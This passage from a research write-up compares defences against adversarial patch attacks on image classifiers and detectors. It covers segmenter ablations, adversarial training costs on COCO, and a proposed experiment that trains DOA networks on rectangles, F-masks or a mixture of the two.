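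RADAP's ablation shows that a segmenter trained on rectangles has trouble mainly with finding the edges of thin or ragged patches. A DOA network has to give the right label with the adversarial pixels still in view, but it never has to outline the patch, so misplaced edges can't explain its failures. F-masks might help it for another reason, such as covering parts of the face that the training rectangles rarely reached, but the segmenter results don't test this.

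According to Li and colleagues, only a few early studies explored adversarial training with patches. Their PBCAT method comes close to training on irregular shapes, but its success against adversarial clothing also depended on which pieces of the square it attacked, so the irregular outline may not explain that success.

Lo and Patel trained a video network on borders, and it had almost no protection against squares. This suggests that replacing rectangles with a thinner shape in training can leave a network vulnerable to rectangles. Training on a mixture of shapes might avoid this. Training on borders lowered accuracy on unaltered videos by 4.4 points, compared with 6.4 for training on squares.

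Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images much more for object detectors. Jiang Liu and colleagues compared SAC with an adversarially trained detector on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Adversarial training lowered the detector's mAP on unaltered images from 49.0 to 40.2, and raised it only from 14.4 to 18.6 under 100×100 patch attacks. They acknowledge that longer training might have helped. SAC left the score on unaltered images at 49.0 and reached 44.0 under an adaptive attack. A defender can train a segmenter on a wider range of masks without changing the detector, and so without giving up accuracy on unaltered images.

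To test the effect on a classifier, researchers could train three otherwise identical DOA networks, one on rectangles, one on F-masks and one on a mixture of both. All the masks would cover 10% of the image, and the attacks inside them would use the same number and size of PGD steps. Because F-masks appear at random places, many of which may be harmless, the software could draw 30 for each photograph, fill each with grey and attack through the one that raises the loss most. For the rectangle network, it could choose among 30 randomly placed rectangles in the same way. Testing all three networks on squares, glasses and new F-masks would show how much of DOA's weakness comes from the training shape.
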